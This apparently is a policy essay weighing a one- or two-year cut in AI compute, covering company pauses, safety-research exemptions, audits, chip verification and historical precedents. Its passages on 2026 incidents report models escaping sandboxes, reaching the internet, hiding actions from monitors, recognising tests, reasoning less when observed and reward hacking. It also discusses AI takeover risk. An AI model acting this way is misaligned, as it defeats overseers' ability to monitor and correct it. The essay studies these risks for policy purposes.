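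The table estimates how much such an exemption would shorten the delay. It starts from a developer that used 60 of its 100 units of compute for research before a one-year cut and has 6 left for research, which makes its progress about six times slower. The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as ordinary research does.

| Extra compute for safety research | Delay if a fifth of it advances capabilities | Delay if all of it does |
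|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 months |
| 5 units | 9.7 months | 8.8 months |
| 25 units | 8.8 months | 4.8 months |

An exemption of 5 units would shorten the delay by little more than a month, even if the developer misused all of it. An exemption of 25 units could halve the delay, so it would need strict checks or a rule that companies publish the results. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate the compute to outside safety organisations, which would have less reason to use it on a company's next model.

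The small exemption looks worthwhile. Without it, capabilities research, customers and safety research would all have to share the remaining chips, and a company that feared its rivals could easily cut safety research first.

### What companies did with the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and what they did with the time gives an idea of how much can be done in weeks or months.

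| When | Company | What stopped | For how long | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Rebuilt the system and rechecked the environments |
| From early April | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until about early summer | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
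| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems and extended monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | Tested smaller runs under stricter controls |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Built a monitor that detects escape attempts |
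| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Had AI agents attack its defences, then fixed the flaws |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment |

The summer pauses followed incidents in which models from both companies had broken into outside systems during security tests. Before its freeze in the spring, Anthropic had been producing practice environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings. A cut in computing power would slow the production of new environments and give reviewers more time to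 check each one.

Some of the results are impressive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so the two-week pause probably explains little of it.

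The pause did not prevent the next incident either. In September, less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its large run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

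UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during its current delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

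Most of this work is security engineering, and engineers' time limited it more than chips did. Engineers whose training clusters stood idle during a cut would be well suited to it. The pauses are much weaker evidence about research into why models misbehave, because they lasted only weeks and companies focused mostly on resuming training.

They also ended differently from Buterin's cut. Anthropic set criteria that each reassigned team had to meet before returning to its old work, and Amodei says he will extend the current delay if he is not satisfied by January. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. A cut with a fixed end date would restore computing power whether or not anyone had met such a standard, but an open-ended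 cut would do much more economic damage.

### Studying today's models or waiting for better ones

People who want time now argue that there is already plenty to study. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that researchers could go on examining existing models even if development stopped tomorrow. Those models misbehave in ways their developers do not fully understand. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents.

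The tests need work too. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. At the normal pace, a developer replaces a model within months, often before anyone has designed a test that it can't recognise. A year with the same models would let researchers design and check better tests. The August study also gives some reason to hope that the fixes would carry over to larger models.

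The AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when more capable AI can help. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo said that a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. But he thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

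New abilities also bring new problems. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks because it had failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company then used those failures to build new tests. Researchers could not have written these tests by studying only older models.

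Both sides could be right about different problems. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, already exists, so researchers can study it now. Hidden failures in AI smarter than its overseers may look quite different from reward hacking. Kokotajlo worries most about those failures because such a system might conceal its aims until it was too late to correct them.

It is uncertain whether AI systems could be trusted to do alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the risk of sabotage and argues that even honest AI systems could produce convincing research with errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, because many alignment questions have no score to check an answer against. People would then train the next model wrongly believing it was safe. A cut might help a little, since the same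 number of human reviewers would have fewer AI results to check.

But a 90 percent cut late in AI development would remove much of the AI labor that makes extra time valuable at that stage. If AI agents did nine tenths of all safety research and humans could not speed up to replace the lost work, cutting the agents tenfold would leave 19 percent of the old output. Safety research would then slow about fivefold, almost as much as AI progress itself, so the cut would gain little. If agents did only a tenth of the work, output would fall by just 9 percent. The case for waiting therefore supports a milder restriction, or a large exemption for safety research, better than it supports using Buterin's switch late.

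### Turning time into lower risk

The AI Futures Project supposes, "for the sake of example", that at full speed AI would take a year and a half to get from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. In its example, that chance might fall to around 40 percent if the US government made companies keep their assessed risk below a set limit while the United States stayed ahead of China.

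With three frontier companies, the project says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. That fits a takeoff of a year and a half, over which the combined risk would be about 42 percent. But the limit is supposed to slow companies down, and if it stretched the takeoff to two and a half years, each company's monthly risk would have to stay below about 0.6 percent to keep the combined risk from rising.

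The project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and neither the 75 nor the 40 percent figure comes from an experiment. The example also does not separate the effect of time from the effect of the rules, which would give companies a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose safer designs. It therefore can't show how much a cut in compute alone would reduce risk.

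Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even with Plan A's decade of delay. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones, because total catastrophe and AI takeover are different outcomes and the two plans differ in much more than their length. If the figures were comparable, they would suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first year or so of extra time.

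The benefit of extra research time depends heavily on how hard one believes alignment is. Suppose someone thinks that solving it will take between three months and ten years of safety research at today's pace, with each doubling of the time within that range equally likely, and that one year of this research can be done before AI becomes dangerous. Without a cut, the chance of success is then 38 percent. A one-year cut that added ten months of safety research would raise it to 54 percent, and one that added four months would raise it to 45 percent.

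Someone who thinks alignment takes at least five years of work would see no benefit, unless governments used the cut to arrange a much longer slowdown.

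## What rules, checks and defences could be built in one to two years?

In one year, governments could probably put independent evaluators inside every frontier company, agree on common tests, inspect the large data centres and repair a lot of insecure software. In two years, they could also pass a licensing law and start fitting existing chips with monitoring equipment. A lasting agreement between the United States and China would take longer, unless much of the preparation had already been done.

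Rules would go out of date more slowly during a cut. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in the two years a government might need to write and pass a law. During a two-year cut, developers would make only about three or four months' worth of normal progress, so horizons would roughly double. Tests and limits chosen at the start would still more or less fit the models at the end.

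### Rules that already exist

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect more than five years after the Commission proposed the underlying law, the AI Act, in April 2021.

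California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, although New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California also makes companies explain how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to accept an audit.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

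### Auditors, tests and licences

Auditors inside a company need security clearance, access to unreleased models and a legal right to stay if the company wants them to leave. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded in-house audit teams "medium" on technological readiness, meaning they would take significant effort to put in place. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

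The supply of auditors may be the tightest limit. METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. At that pace, a single team would take about a year to repeat the exercise at five companies.

Financial auditing shows how fast a government can move after a scandal. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and within eight months Congress had created a new regulator for auditors. Its staff inspected the four largest audit firms in 2003. Large companies had to begin yearly audits of their internal controls in late 2004, three years after Enron's collapse, even though the profession already had tens of thousands of trained people.

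Shared tests are further along. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. A year later, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Barnett and colleagues gave outside evaluation their top grade, but gave only a medium grade to defining capability thresholds, the test results that would oblige a company to stop or to improve its security. Governments can run the same test within weeks but still take years to agree on which score should block a release.

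A licensing system could use those results. A company would have to submit a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to run, and a regulator would accept or reject it. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in July 1988. The rules came into force in 1993, and by late 1995 the regulator had accepted a case for every existing installation. A regulator of frontier AI could move faster because it would have only a few companies to deal with. But engineers understood oil platforms far better than anyone understands large AI models, so the first safety cases for AI would probably be poor.

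Lawmakers would also have to decide which training runs need a licence and which are too large to allow at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals whose strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 66 times the lowest limit to train GPT-5, while the highest limit would have allowed Grok 4.

Any such limit would also have to fall over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that stops training runs above a compute limit. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a developer matched an earlier result with less compute. If software efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, the panel would have to lower the limit to a sixth of its level each year to keep capability from rising. The cut in computing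 power would slow these efficiency gains, because researchers would find new algorithms at perhaps a quarter to half their usual speed.

### Checking an agreement between states

Countries that distrust each other would want to know that nobody has hidden chips, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that the chips in those sites do only what the agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem this way and find that ruling out hidden chips is the hardest part.

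New chips are the easiest to track, because inspectors could watch the handful of factories that make them. In monitored data centres, inspectors could use cameras and power measurements and ask the owner to rerun a sample of its work. If they were still unsure, they could have the power to the whole building switched off.

Existing chips are scattered. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size has the same type of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule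 out a government hiding a site with even 100,000 chips, though they think it would be difficult. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Hidden chips matter more under a 90 percent cut than under a mild rule. Based on the earlier estimate of OpenAI's chips, a 90 percent cut in 2025 would have left the company with the equivalent of 30,000 to 60,000 H100s. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would then have had more compute than OpenAI.

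Much of the technology for checking how countries use chips is not ready. Of the 35 measures that Barnett and colleagues graded in July 2025, 15 faced no technological hurdles, 12 needed significant effort and 8 had no working prototype. Data-centre inspections, shipment tracking and whistleblower channels were ready. The measures that were not ready included monitoring built into the chips, which is close to what Buterin's switch requires.

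*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier work. Governments could use whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies with little preparation, but how well these work depends on how loyal the cheaters' accomplices are. Security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure power use could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

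Equipment added to existing chips is the most promising option for a cut that comes soon. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes taps that record a cryptographic fingerprint of the data passing between machines. The owner keeps the data and must later produce samples that inspectors choose at random. This happens inside a sealed facility, where computers check the samples against the fingerprints and disclose only whether the work broke the rules. The goal is a system that could be installed in weeks or months, using parts already in production, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. It would still need guards, cameras and an agreed way to tell a broken sensor from an attempt to cheat.

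Most of this exists only as a design. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment on racks in a research cluster, and the team will publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. These are sensible experiments, but a rack holds a few dozen chips and a frontier training run can use more than 100,000.

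Current technology favours starting with a crude rule, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can confirm that its chips are serving customers and not training a new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspections as something countries could begin at once, provided they let the inspectors in. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants for this work, better monitoring could be ready in one to two years. Buterin's cut would last as long, so governments could use that time to build the monitoring they need to replace the cut with a subtler rule.

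### Plan A and a deal with China

*AI 2040: Plan A* gives the most detailed plan for what could follow. In its scenario, the United States and China jointly control new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and audit both. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

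The plan does not go slower, because agreements break down over time. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. A secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would also catch up eventually, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that contributors to the AI 2040 plan give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. At a constant annual risk, the chance of failure in the first two years would be about 12 percent. A 90 percent cut would be far more expensive to keep, so its chance of failure would be higher. Friedman also reports that the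 project rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

His main objection is that monitoring can show that a country broke a rule but can't make the rule politically acceptable. China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be most reluctant to make. He would start with smaller steps, including crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and inspections of declared civilian data centres. This order seems right, although a crisis severe enough to trigger Buterin's switch might make both governments accept terms they would refuse today.

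A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A was too lenient and wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI algorithms, as the United States has for some radar and nuclear secrets, because a more efficient algorithm could make limits on data centres useless. The project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Leaked algorithms would matter less over one or two years than over ten, since few developers would have the chips to use them.

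In September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use these talks to prepare ways of checking an agreement. It also wants industry and government to build a fully verifiable data centre, which would let both sides find out which checks work before relying on them.

Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that such trials are worth doing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. In 1988, each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions, which helped them agree on how to check the limit.

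### Defences against hacking and engineered disease

A shortage of AI chips would not much delay most of the lasting defences Buterin wants, because hospitals that need new software and factories that need equipment have other bottlenecks.

Cyber defence would start with finding and fixing flaws in important systems. A deadline can speed up this work, as it did with the year 2000 bug. In mid-1997, only about a fifth of the US government's critical systems could handle the change of date, and by December 1999 nearly all could. That job was large but well defined, and replacing the foundations of computer security takes longer. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers. It published its first standards in 2024, and the government aims to finish the switch by 2035.

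A one- or two-year campaign could therefore fix many known weaknesses but would leave a lot of old software in place. Defenders would also lose much of the AI help they now use to find flaws, unless governments gave them priority on the remaining chips. Attackers who already had a capable open-weight model and a few machines would lose less of theirs.

The quickest defences against engineered disease are requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, stockpiling good masks and testing wastewater for new pathogens. The United States published a framework for screening DNA orders in 2024, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Drug makers can't produce a vaccine until they know the pathogen, but they can have factories and a basic design ready. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100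 days of identifying a new threat.

### Is one year of "wartime mode" worth a hundred?

Buterin claims that a year in "wartime mode" is easily worth a hundred years of complacent work. This is hard to test, but some emergency efforts and scientific pauses give some idea of how plausible it is.

| Case | What came out of it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 call by scientists to postpone some recombinant-DNA experiments | NIH safety guidelines | 23 months |
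| 2014 US pause on funding some gain-of-function research | A government review procedure | 38 months |
| Covid-19 vaccines | First authorised vaccines | 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | End of US, Soviet and British nuclear tests above ground and under water | 9 months after the Cuban missile crisis, almost 5 years after talks began |
| START I | Cuts to long-range nuclear weapons, with inspections | 9 years of talks, 3 more to take effect |
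| New START | Further cuts, with inspections | 1 year of talks, 10 months more to take effect |

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence for Buterin's argument. They took eleven months, whereas a vaccine usually takes about ten years and the previous record, for mumps, was around four. Governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. But researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades and had already learned from related viruses how to design the key protein. Without that earlier work, an emergency year would have produced much less.

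Still, comparing speeds may understate the value of urgency. Two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had not led to an approved vaccine for people, because interest faded when the outbreaks did. Another decade at the old pace might have produced nothing. Buterin is right if he means that people in an emergency finish things they would otherwise leave unfinished, but these cases don't support a hundredfold gain in speed.

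The most encouraging scientific pause was in recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone the experiments that seemed most worrying. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on provisional safety rules, which let most of the work resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that required stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous experiments. The NIH loosened them over the next few years as the risks turned out to be smaller than people had feared. But the field was tiny compared with AI, and few companies had money at stake.

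The pause on gain-of-function research went worse. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It commissioned a study of risks and benefits, asked an advisory board for recommendations and published guidance, but it didn't adopt a review procedure and lift the pause until December 2017. Officials then sent only a handful of projects through the review, and in 2025 Trump ordered a new pause while the government rewrote the rules. Adopting the first procedure took more than three years, even though the question was much narrower than how to govern AI.

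These cases differ mainly in who was harmed by delay. During the pandemic, people died every day that a vaccine was late. The gain-of-function pause held up a few laboratories but harmed nobody powerful. A 90 percent cut would cost investors and companies enormous sums every month, so officials would feel urgency. But they might direct it at turning the chips back on instead of building safeguards.

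Arms treaties are faster to negotiate when they build on earlier work. New START took about a year because the United States and Russia already knew how to count and inspect each other's missiles from START I, which had taken nine years. The test ban came quickly after the Cuban missile crisis, but it left out underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A quick AI accord would probably have similar gaps.

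### What has to start before the cut

The table gives rough judgements, based on these precedents and the state of the technology in late 2026.

| Measure | Possible within one year | Possible within two years | Needed before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | Teams at every frontier company | Regular reports to a regulator | Trained auditors and a legal right of access |
| Shared tests | Common tests of hacking and biological skills | Agreed scores that block a release | Test teams that governments trust |
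| Licences and safety cases | Temporary limits under emergency powers | A law and the first safety cases | A draft law |
| Checks on chips | Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Monitors on some existing chips | A register of chips and tested prototypes |
| US-China accord | Hotline and advance notice of large training runs | A narrow treaty | Regular talks and joint trials |
| Cyber defence | Repairs to the most important systems | Repairs across most public services | Lists of what needs repair |
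| Disease defence | Checks on DNA orders, a vaccine for a known virus | More factories and mask stockpiles | Vaccine designs and spare factory capacity |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) argues that early research and policy work would reduce the cost and security risk of later agreements. IFP suggests starting with modest sums, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

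Buterin's switch would need the longest lead time. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, every new chip carries the part the switch needs, and nobody adds the part to old chips, then 60 percent of all computing power would have it after one year, 90 percent after two and a half years, and 99 percent after five. Adding the part to existing machines would be quicker, but someone would have to design a version that rival governments trust. A government that wanted the cut sooner would have to send inspectors to turn off the power.

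### Would governments waste the time or never give it back?

A legislature that knows it has two years may well do nothing for the first 18 months, and sceptics have good examples of wasted time. In 2022, after a pandemic that had killed millions, the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next one, and Congress did not provide it. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

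It would be best to agree on a short list of tasks, with a date for each, before ordering the cut. IFP similarly argues for preparing now, because it expects draconian measures, such as a broad ban on data centres, if people become frightened before officials have a plan. Much of the preparation would be useful even without a cut, since hospitals, for example, need better security anyway.

Sceptics also worry that temporary limits tend to last. In December 2015, Congress added a clause to its yearly spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of gene-edited embryos. The clause expires every year, but Congress has kept renewing it. Officials loosened the NIH guidelines, by contrast, because of evidence that scientists had collected.

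Buterin's design makes this worry more serious than he acknowledges. When the cut was due to end, any one of the three international bodies could keep the machines off by refusing to sign the weekly approval, and so could a dispute among them. Under Congress's clause, by contrast, a deadlock over the yearly spending law could let the limit lapse.

The bodies could solve this by signing the approvals for the weeks after the end date and publishing them when the cut began. Every machine would then restart on schedule, even if the signers had changed their minds. But the bodies could no longer extend the cut if the auditors, tests or monitors were not ready.
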